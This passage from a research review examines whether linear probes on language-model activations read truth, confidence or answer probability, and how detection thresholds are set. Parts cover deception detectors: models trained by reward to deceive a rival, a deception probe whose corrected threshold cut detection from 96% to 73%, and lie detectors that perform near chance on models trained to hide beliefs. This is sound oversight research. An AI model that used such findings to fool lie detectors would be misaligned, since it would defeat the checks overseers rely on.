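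Wording matters more in other datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) studies a direction intended to reveal that a model knows something it denies knowing. Removing the part of the direction that tracked wording lowered its score on one full dataset from 0.865 to 0.349. On a subset where the lies and the honest denials used identical text, the direction scored 0.79 with or without that part. Identical text is a strong control, but they were replies to different questions, so the direction may still be detecting a difference between the questions.

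An outside text encoder can test whether a probe reads plausibility or fame, which an n-gram classifier can't do because it contains no knowledge of the world. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, asked language models whether true facts from two large databases were true and recorded which ones each model got right. They then tried to predict those results using only vectors from separate encoders. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best encoder reached an AUC of 0.81 on one database and 0.69 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.59 for a classifier that used Llama's own activations.

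The encoders had no access to Llama's internals, so they must have used something about the facts themselves, perhaps how well known the subjects are. A probe on Llama's activations could use the same thing. But an encoder may also represent the fact, such as that Canberra is Australia's capital, and could then classify the statement correctly for the same reason as a good probe. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the encoders may have learned from text written by the models they were predicting. Beating an outside encoder is therefore a hard test, and a probe that fails it may still be reading the fact.

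Sometimes a simple property of the test items almost determines the labels. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task that depends on whether identifiers exist in a fixed database. For a Qwen model, predicting the label from the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Adding activations to signals from the output raised the AUC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, where there was more room to improve, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

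### General confidence

Some probes predict, before a model answers a question, whether its answer will be correct. For each of six models, *No Answer Needed* (2025) takes the activation at the end of general trivia questions and finds the direction that separates those the model goes on to answer correctly from those it gets wrong. On trivia, a classifier using an outside encoder predicted correctness better than the direction did for five of the six models. On questions about notable people and about cities, the direction did better for all six. For Llama 3.3 70B, the direction's AUC on cities was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for the outside encoder. The activations therefore contain information about the model's own abilities that isn't available from the question's text, although the direction was close to guessing on mathematical word problems.

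The paper suggests that this direction reads confidence. It can't be reading whether a particular answer is true, because there is no answer yet. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores. Mistral 7B gave the correct birth years for both Charles Darwin and the actor David Keith, but the question about Darwin scored among the highest and the one about Keith among the lowest. If a truth probe also picks up this confidence, it may give higher scores to all statements about Darwin, including false ones. Comparing answers to the same question, as K does, removes the effect of any confidence that all the candidates share.

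A network may also not represent correctness at all. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, which is within the variation between test runs. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world "that the model need not represent". By contrast, the model itself chooses whether to refuse or make something up, so its activations have to reflect that choice.

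*Revealing economic facts* (2025) is evidence that probes can read more than a model's confidence. With only a few dozen labelled examples, linear models trained on activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language models' own answers did, especially for less common statistics. Confidence can't explain this, because the probes had to estimate a value, not just judge whether a statement was true. But a probe could combine related information about a region to estimate a statistic that the model never stored, so an accurate estimate doesn't show that the network represents that particular fact.

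### How probable the model finds the answer

A language model usually gives more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, so a probe that seems to read truth may just be reading the model's preference. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, tested this directly. They group together all the texts that give the same answer and call the group that answer's basin. The answer's mass is the total probability of the texts in its basin:

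mass(answer) = sum of P(text | question) over all texts that give that answer

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.40, "It's Sydney" with 0.15, "Canberra" with 0.30, "It's Canberra" with 0.10 and "Melbourne" with 0.05. The total probability is then 0.55 for Sydney, 0.40 for Canberra and 0.05 for Melbourne.

According to the hypothesis, activations at the end of an answer move along one shared direction as the answer's mass increases. Before the model answers, another direction tracks how concentrated the masses are, measured by the sum of their squares. In the example, this sum is 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05² = 0.465, which is the chance that two sampled answers agree. Given two new questions, probes on the activation at the end of each question correctly picked the one with more concentrated masses 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for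 guessing. The probes in *No Answer Needed* may be picking up this concentration, since a model is usually more likely to be right when its sampled answers agree.

To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on science, social bias and safety. The main experiment had these steps:

1. Show the model each question with lettered options, average the logits for each option over different orderings, and convert them into masses.
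2. For one probe, choose training pairs in which the correct answer has much more mass than the wrong one.
3. For a second probe, choose pairs in which the correct answer has much less mass.
4. Label the correct answers as correct in both cases, and train both probes in the same way.
5. On new questions, pick the option that each probe scores highest.

The baseline picks the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token. For all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the first kind of probe beat this baseline and the second kind fell below it. The training labels for both kinds were all accurate. The second kind had apparently learned to treat less probable answers as correct, which is a bad rule for most questions.

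Yu and colleagues then removed all correct answers from the training data. Using 100 questions, they trained a probe to score the most probable wrong answer to each question above the least probable one. These are the shares of new science questions that each method answered correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Log-probability baseline | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
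|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

The training data for the probes in the last column contained no correct answers, yet these probes were almost as accurate as the others. On the safety questions, they also beat the baseline by 5 to 15 percentage points. They had learned which answers the model prefers, but a researcher who saw only their accuracies might conclude that they had found a representation of truth.

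These results don't rule out a separate representation of truth. A probe trained where correct answers always had less mass could have fit the labels using either truth or mass, and the results show only that it relied heavily on mass. The pattern was weaker on mathematical word problems. Probes trained where correct answers had more mass still did better for all four models, but for Gemma 3 4B both kinds of probe beat the baseline.

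### Correctness directions and their baselines

The log-probability of an answer's text may be a weak baseline, and a second study also relies on it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that points from wrong answers to correct ones. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct answer, and then averaged the results:

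direction = average of [*h*(correct answer) − mean *h*(wrong answers)]

They compared this with a direction that points from no answer to the correct answer:

direction = average of [*h*(correct answer) − *h*(no answer)]

The second direction, found by subtracting the activation for an empty answer, chose the correct option on only 27.6% of science questions for Gemma 2 2B, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, even though it was more consistent from question to question. The direction based on wrong answers chose correctly 66.5% of the time, and the log-probability baseline 44.4%. Subtracting the activation for an empty answer mostly finds a direction for the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, however, the two directions were nearly identical and both worked fairly well.

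Armstrong and colleagues suggest that models contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect. The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the baseline scored only 29% to 40% across five models and a direction learned from the test's own questions added 38 to 52 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from a poor way of asking the model, since a model that saw all the options with letters and picked one might also beat the baseline. The advantage disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. On trivia questions, using a direction learned from science questions to pick among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the different format of the generated answers.

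The same concern applies to the answer-basin results. Yu and colleagues got their masses from lettered options but used the log-probability of each option's text as the baseline. A probe trained on those masses may beat the baseline because it learned to reproduce the model's lettered choices. That supports their view of what the probe reads, but it doesn't show that the probe recovers more than the model would output if prompted well.

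### What this means for false beliefs

In the Australian example, the model assigns a mass of 0.55 to Sydney and 0.40 to Canberra. A probe that follows mass would score the Sydney statement higher, even though Canberra is the capital. This would make it a worse measure of truth but possibly a better measure of belief, since its scores would match the answer to which the model assigns more mass.

*Not One Belief* (2026) trains a probe to predict correctness from a model's first reply, then applies the same probe, without retraining, as a user continues the conversation. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. If the probe had read only whether an answer was correct, the model's commitment to that answer shouldn't have mattered.

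*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) aims for this kind of measure. It collects questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, and averages the difference between the activations for the correct option and the wrong ones to get a direction. On a new question, it takes the option furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises as correct. Using the model's own answers as labels brings the method closer to measuring belief, but all of those answers are also true, so the direction may track either truth or belief.

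A preference is also weaker than a belief, because even a guess favours some answer. If a probe only reproduces the output probabilities, a researcher could read them from the output without it. Such a probe is also useless for catching lies, because when a model lies, it gives most of its probability to the lie.

But probes don't always follow the output. In the hidden-knowledge study, a probe sometimes ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1%. The most informative questions for testing a probe are those the model gets wrong. If the probe favours the correct answer on these, it reads something beyond the model's output. If it favours the model's answer, it may be measuring belief, but it can't be trusted as a measure of truth.

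### Shifting and erasing a direction

The controls so far concern what a probe can read. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation and see whether the model's answers change. For a direction *d* of length 1, they can either shift the activation or erase its component along the direction:

shifted *h* = *h* + α*d*

erased *h* = *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

The remaining layers then run as usual. A fair comparison requires a change of the same size along a random direction, because any large enough change can alter an answer.

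If erasing a direction doesn't change a model's answers, the model may still use the information. Suppose an activation stores topic in its first entry and truth in its second and third, so that a true statement gives (4, 1, 1) and a false one gives (4, −1, −1). A probe that reads only the second entry classifies both correctly. Erasing that entry gives (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1), and later layers can still read truth from the third. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues for this reason that erasing a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information. The better procedure is to train a new probe on the altered activations. If that probe still recovers the fact, we should expect the model's answers to stay the same.

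A direction that predicts truth accurately may also have little effect on a model's answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* studies models that answer truthfully to an ally but deceive a rival. A probe trained on both situations recovered the truth perfectly. Yet in a version of Gemma 9B trained by reward to deceive, adding the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that was only instructed to deceive, a direction learned just from conversations with the ally changed the answers much more, although it predicted the truth less accurately.

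The same paper notes that even if adding a fixed shift every time changes a model's answers, this can't distinguish use of the truth from a bias towards one answer. A shift towards the answer "TRUE" would correct a model that denied a true statement, but it would also make the model accept false ones. A convincing test therefore has to include both true and false statements, and the effect should also appear in tasks that depend on the fact without asking about it. An effect in those tasks is closer to what Herrmann and Levinstein mean by use.

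Shifting activations may also work by strengthening what the model already prefers. Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between activations for correct and wrong answers and added the result to Gemma 3 4B's activations on new questions. When the correct answer was already more probable, its log-probability rose more than the wrong answer's, but when the wrong answer was more probable, the same shift favoured the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues similarly found that pushing Llama 8B's activations along truth directions had little effect when the model initially favoured a wrong answer, and much more when it was already confident in the right one. Both results suggest that these directions affect how strongly the model commits to an answer, and that they can't be relied on to correct a false belief.

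### Testing the four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). They trained linear probes, with controls, on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

| Standard | Result |
|---|---|
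| Accuracy | Large models distinguished true from false strongly |
| Use | Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across domains |

The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some philosophical accounts. One is minimal functionalism, under which a state only has to play roughly the role of a belief to count as one.

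This is the most complete positive case so far, but it is stronger for models in general than for any one fact. A direction that tracked the probability mass of answers could also be accurate, change behaviour and work across domains, because models assign more probability to correct answers in most domains. Coherence is harder to get by accident, and the models did only moderately well on it. To find out whether a model represents "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, a researcher would need to check coherence for that statement, because a good average could hide a contradiction there.

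## How thresholds are set and why they shift

A researcher needs a threshold for a probe's score before reporting that the model believes a statement such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The usual rules for choosing a threshold can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores. A threshold that works on one set of statements can also fail on another, because a change of wording often moves all the scores up or down together.

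### The usual rules

The simplest rule turns the score into a probability and counts a statement as true if the probability is above 0.5. This minimises the number of mistakes if the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements scored 0.7 are true. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best threshold moves. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studies a scoring scheme that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* points for declining to answer. An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so the best threshold is *t*, above which answering scores higher on average than declining.

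Another rule uses labelled data to find the best trade-off between catching true statements and letting false ones through. Youden's point is the threshold with the highest value of

*J* = detection rate − false-alarm rate

Here the detection rate is the share of true statements that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements that do. Guessing gives a *J* of 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that (*J* + 1)/2 is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false statements. Youden's point therefore gives true and false statements equal weight, however many there are of each.

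A researcher who mainly wants to avoid false alarms can set the false-alarm rate in advance. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the false statements' scores. This rule doesn't limit the number of misses. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, calculated both this threshold and Youden's point for probes that detect errors in chains of arithmetic. The two thresholds nearly coincided because the probes separated the classes almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.98.

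When the classes overlap, the choice of rule matters. The four invented scores from earlier were 2.0 for Paris, 0.5 for Sydney, −0.5 for Canberra and −1.5 for Lyon.

| Threshold | Counted as believed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0 | Paris, Sydney | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| −1 | Paris, Sydney, Canberra | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5, does no better than guessing here. Thresholds of 1 and −1 tie for Youden's point, but the network counts as believing neither claim about Australia at 1 and both at −1. A 1% limit on false alarms would break the tie in favour of the higher threshold.

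Researchers usually fit these rules to labels that record whether each statement is true, so a false belief counts as a false alarm. Under the 1% rule, only 1% of the false statements used to set the threshold can count as believed. If the network believes 3% of them, the rule misses at least two thirds of those false beliefs, however good the probe is. A researcher could set the threshold on falsehoods that the network almost certainly rejects, such as "The capital of France is a teaspoon", but that threshold may be too low for plausible falsehoods. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead set the threshold at the lowest probability of truth among the statements that their probe already classifies as the model's beliefs.

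### The 0.5 rule on a single fact

For a question about the Volvo B58, a threshold of 0.5 rejects correct answers on one measure of a model and accepts wrong answers on another measure of the same model. The probe used by Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers perfectly, but its highest score was 0.465, so none of them counts as believed. The model's P(True) was above 0.5 for four answers, including the wrong answers "BMW Group" (0.98) and "BMW" (0.94).

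A better threshold would fix the probe's result, since any value between 0.065 and 0.080 separates the correct answers from the wrong ones. No threshold does this for P(True), because "BMW" scores higher than the correct answer "Volvo". The probe's usable range is narrow, though, and finding it requires knowing which answers are correct. The probe's scores may be low because of how the researchers trained it. Its examples of correct answers were all answers the model gave by default, whereas "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples.

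### A model that always answers YES

A misplaced threshold can also distort a model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The test had 600 valid conclusions, covering 30 logical structures in 20 topics each, and 600 invalid ones that each differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not".

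The model answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, which the researchers had generated by fixed rules. Changing the order of the two options made no difference.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on 29 of the logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. The probe's AUC was 0.964. They also calculated the model's logit margin, here the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, which needs no training. Its AUC was 0.887, so it usually ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. However, all 1,200 margins were above 0, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model would always choose YES if it had to pick one of the two answers.

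Moving the threshold corrected most of the errors. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, again repeating this until each of the 30 had been the test case. Counting an answer as YES only when the margin exceeded about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81%. This requires no labelled examples, but it works only because half of the conclusions are valid. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for facts, which is the share of statements that a model believes.

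Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above 0, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins, and little by improving how well the model told valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The offset also depends on the wording of the question. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, using five models. Accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), and beyond about 2 standard deviations it was near 50% however well the margin ranked the conclusions. A correction fitted on one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on another with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by 2 standard deviations. If factual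 questions behave the same way, a model could appear to represent Sydney as the capital under one phrasing but not another, even if it ranks the cities identically under both.

The premises are in the prompt, so this task tests logical validity rather than recall of stored facts. Some of the signal isn't about logic, because a probe that saw only the conclusion had an AUC of 0.817. This suggests that many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. The large offset may be a problem mainly for small models, since Qwen3-4B was already 93% accurate and a correction didn't help. Qwen3-8B fell to 85%, but this was because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94%.

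### Misplaced threshold, misaligned readout or absent knowledge

When a model's answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues use the AUCs of the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations. The readout is the network's last step, which turns its final activation into logits.

| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the threshold |
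| Misaligned readout | Near chance | Ranks well | Use the activations |
| Absent knowledge | Near chance | Near chance | None of these |

In Qwen3-0.6B, most of the problem was a misplaced threshold. The margin's AUC was 0.887 and the probe's was 0.964, which suggests a smaller problem with the readout that no threshold can fix. The difference in AUC was only about 0.01 in the 4B and 8B models.

Knowledge seemed to be absent when Qwen3-0.6B had to work out an ant's position after four to six moves on a grid. The margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, though a failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. With two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, which don't fit neatly into any row of the table.

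The table doesn't cover every kind of failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, one order of the options gave a margin AUC of 0.03, which means the model ranked nearly every pair backwards. Reversing the scores would fix this, but moving the threshold couldn't.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already present in the logits. Their experiment supports this for logical validity. But a misplaced threshold can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, because an offset doesn't change their measure, K.

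### A mistake in a 1% false-alarm rate

A small change in how researchers calculate a threshold can greatly alter a published result. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented a deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. Goldowsky-Dill et al. had reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate.

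The published method averages the probe's scores over the tokens in each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses score above it. The released code instead pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Since detection fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the old one must have allowed more than 1% false alarms. This could happen if a few short responses had high scores. Suppose 95 responses have 100 tokens each and low scores, while five responses have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short responses contribute only 50 of the 9,550 tokens, about 0.5%, so the 99th percentile of token scores falls among the low scores. All five short responses then cause false alarms, making the false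 alarm rate 5% instead of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues also tested detectors on new sets of lies, for which they had to verify what the models believed. For lies requested by a prompt, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For models trained to hide something, they kept only responses whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. In two kinds of these models, they also checked that the belief affected new tasks, such as translating a sentence whose grammar depends on the user's gender.

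On the trained models, the probe's median AUC was 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, barely above guessing. This gap can come from a misplaced threshold or from a strict one chosen deliberately to limit false alarms. If the scores for lies and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.75 would detect only about 9% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate. Its balanced accuracy would then be 0.54, compared with 0.68 at Youden's point, the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy.

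Another probe, which reads activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", had the same median AUC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The researchers also set its threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. Under the same assumption about the curves, a balanced accuracy that high requires a false-alarm rate well above 1%, so the threshold's false-alarm rate probably did rise on the new data.

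### A change of writing style

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) measured how much writing style alone affects a truth probe. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. For each of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes on the textbook versions and tested them on new facts in every style.

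The average AUC was 0.775 in the textbook style and about 0.10 lower in the others. The thresholds were much less stable. For one model, Youden's point ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another. Each test set had only 200 statements, so some of this variation is probably due to chance. Even so, a researcher could not safely use a threshold chosen in one style for another, although the facts were the same.

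The choice of threshold rule mattered less in the textbook style, where training and test statements looked alike. Accuracy averaged 70% with a threshold of 0.5 and 73% with the threshold at Youden's point.

### What a flag means when false beliefs are rare

Even if the scores don't shift, a flag is less likely to be correct when false beliefs are rare. Suppose a researcher runs a detector only on false statements and flags those that score above a threshold as false beliefs. The detector flags 95% of the falsehoods the model believes and 5% of those it doesn't. The table shows the results for 10,000 false statements.

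| | Base rate of 2% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Real false beliefs | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 190 | 1,900 |
| Wrong flags | 490 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 28% | 83% |

At a base rate of 2%, nearly three quarters of the flags are wrong. For 83% of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%. A researcher who validated the detector on a dataset with many false beliefs would greatly overestimate the share of its flags that are correct.

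*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a real example from a different kind of detector. On two datasets where most or all cases were positive, an average of 95.5% of the detector's flags were correct. On a third, where 10.5% of cases were positive, only 18.3% of its flags were correct. The arithmetic used in the table predicted 17.7%.

A change in base rate can also hide a shift in the scores. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tests fake-news classifiers on topics they hadn't seen in training. For one classifier, the share of flags that were correct fell from 99.3% to 70.1% as the base rate fell from 46% to 12%. The paper attributes this to a threshold that no longer suits the base rate. But the published figures imply that the false-alarm rate rose from about 0.6% to 5.5%. If it had stayed at 0.6%, about 96% of the flags would still have been correct. Most of the fall therefore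 came from higher scores on the negative cases rather than from the change in base rate.

The base rate also affects Youden's point. If a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities that a statement is a false belief, Youden's point is at the base rate. Flagging one more statement with probability *p* adds, on average, *p* correct flags and 1 − *p* wrong ones. Dividing these by the total numbers of false beliefs and other statements gives the changes in the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *J*, the difference between the two rates, rises exactly when *p* is above the base rate. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) found roughly this pattern in hospital data. Youden's point was close to the share of patients who died, while a threshold of 0.5 missed many deaths.

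Youden's point is a reasonable threshold for finding patients at risk, but a poor one for judging what a model believes. At a base rate of 2%, it would flag a statement with only a 3% chance of being a false belief. Collot and colleagues recommend *J* for a different purpose, choosing a classifier to compare how often models misbehave. In one of their examples, *J* is higher for a classifier that catches 76% of violations than for one that catches 57%, but only 32% of the first classifier's flags are correct, compared with 41% of the second's.

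An imperfect detector can still estimate how many false beliefs a model has, even if many individual flags are wrong. If *x* is the true base rate, the share of statements flagged is

share flagged = detection rate × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

At a base rate of 2%, the detector in the table flags 6.8% of cases. Working backwards, (6.8% − 5%)/(95% − 5%) gives 2% again. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 6% and the researcher assumed 5%, the estimate would be 3.1%, about 1.5 times the true figure.

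### Recalibration

If scores have shifted, a researcher can refit the conversion from scores to probabilities using labelled statements like those in the test. Mishra and colleagues measured the average gap between the probabilities a probe assigns and the actual share of correct statements. Across four models and four styles, the gap averaged 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve, reduced it to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible series of steps, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because there were too few statements to fit it well. A probe usually counts as well calibrated if the gap is below 0.05, but even with Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style missed that standard.

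Correcting the threshold alone may require few labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On seven test sets where 13% to 29% of the cases were positive, the old threshold's accuracy was on average 23 percentage points below the best possible. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because rejecting every case would have been right 71% to 87% of the time. The probes also ranked cases only moderately well, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.76, and a new threshold can't improve that.

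Recalibration may also fail on new data. Moon recalibrated P(True) and accepted an answer only when the result exceeded *t*. When the labels came from the test questions and *t* was 0.5, this worked better than letting the models decide when to reply "I abstain". When the labels came from one trivia dataset, the questions came from another, and *t* was 0.75, it did worse than the models' own decisions. Stating the threshold in the prompt isn't a good substitute either. When the models could reply "I abstain", raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed how often they did so by less than one percentage point.

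After recalibration on statements labeled true or false, a score of 0.7 is the chance that a statement is true, not the chance that the model believes it. This is a problem when the model has false beliefs. To calibrate a measure of belief, researchers would first have to establish by some other method which statements the model believes.

### Separate thresholds for each topic

Average calibration error can be low even when calibration is poor on particular topics. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) calibrates scores for hallucinations (answers that a model has made up) within groups such as topics, and reports the calibration error for the worst topic as well as the average. The error for the worst topic is a useful check on any threshold meant for many kinds of fact.

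Setting a separate threshold for each topic requires enough labelled statements in that topic, and the 1% rule requires many. With 50 false statements about a topic, one false alarm is a rate of 2%. Separate thresholds also cannot fix weak ranking. In the medical study, the average AUC ranged from 0.71 for rheumatology to 0.86 for nephrology, so rheumatology would have more errors even with the best possible threshold.

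Per-topic thresholds can also hide the false beliefs that a researcher is looking for. Suppose a model believes 1% of the false statements about capitals and 20% of those about medicine. If the researcher uses truth labels to set a 1% false-alarm rate within each topic, only 1% of the false statements in each will count as believed. The medical threshold will then be so high that it misses at least 19 of every 20 false beliefs about medicine. With a shared threshold, the researcher would at least see that false medical statements score unusually high, but would still have to rule out an offset caused by medical wording.

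### Reporting score gaps

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the difference between two scores. In the invented example, Sydney scores 0.5 and Canberra scores −0.5, so the difference is 1. Adding 3 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues reported differences in their role-play study because chat formatting shifts the probe's scores.

A gap still depends on the probe's scale, since doubling every score also doubles the gap. Reference statements solve this. If we set the Lyon statement to 0 and the Paris statement to 1, then

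rescaled score = (score + 1.5)/(2.0 + 1.5)

Sydney gets 0.57 and Canberra 0.29, and neither number changes if we add a constant to all four original scores or double them. In practice, a researcher would use as references the average score of many known truths and the average score of many known falsehoods, all written in the same format as the statements under test. If the references were plain sentences and the test statements were chat messages, the offset between the two formats would remain.

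The gap alone can't establish a false belief. If Sydney scored 0.95 on this scale and Canberra 0.67, the gap would still be about 0.28, but the Sydney statement would score almost as high as a known truth. If they scored 0.30 and 0.02, both statements would be closer to the known falsehoods than to the known truths. Reporting the rescaled scores with the gap lets readers distinguish these cases and see how much a verdict of "believed" depends on the threshold.

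## Telling a false belief from ignorance and failed recall

Even a well-placed threshold only sorts statements into believed and not believed. Suppose a truth probe gives a low score to "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The model may reject the statement because it believes that Sydney is the capital, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact in a form it can't retrieve when asked. Only the first is a false belief, but a low score is compatible with all three.

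| State of the model | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Rejects the true statement | It gives the same wrong answer across phrasings, and its answers to related questions fit that answer |
| Has no view | Its answers vary, and the true and false statements both score like statements about invented places |
| Never stored the fact | It can't complete the fact even after the text that preceded it in training, or the fact is missing from the training data |
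| Stored the fact but can't retrieve it | It completes the fact in its original context or picks it from a list, but fails on a direct question |

The rows can overlap. A model that never stored the fact will often have no belief about it, but it may also infer a wrong answer and give it consistently. A model may even have stored "Canberra" and still answer "Sydney" every time. Evidence that a model stored the truth therefore doesn't rule out a false belief.

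### An early account of the disagreements

By 2023, several researchers had found that probes could correctly classify statements that the model's own answers got wrong, and some compared this to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often the comparison fits. They used two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions. In their example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe favoured "no". They sorted such disagreements by how confident each side was:

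- **"Deception"**: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept the word from earlier work and don't claim that the models intended anything.
- **Confabulation**: the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity**: the outputs do better on some questions and the probe on others.

"Deception" was common on only one of the three sets, a collection of factual claims called CREAK, and the probes made many errors there too. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, since they gave middling probabilities where the outputs were confidently wrong. Some of it came from training on labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on true question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets.

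The outputs were 50% to 51% accurate on CREAK, while the probes were 64% and 71% accurate. A misplaced threshold could produce accuracy that low, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt might change the result substantially. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

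When a model gives a confident wrong answer and a probe's score falls near the middle of its scale, this looks more like ignorance than hidden knowledge. But an ordinary probe has no separate output for ignorance, and a score near the middle may also mean that the probe works badly.

### A probe with a third answer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add "neither" to the possible verdicts. On their definition, a statement is true for a model if the model's stored knowledge supports it strongly enough, and false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough. If neither has enough support, the statement is neither true nor false for the model. They reject three assumptions behind most earlier probes:

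- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** On this assumption, weak support for a statement counts as support for its negation, which leaves no room for ignorance.
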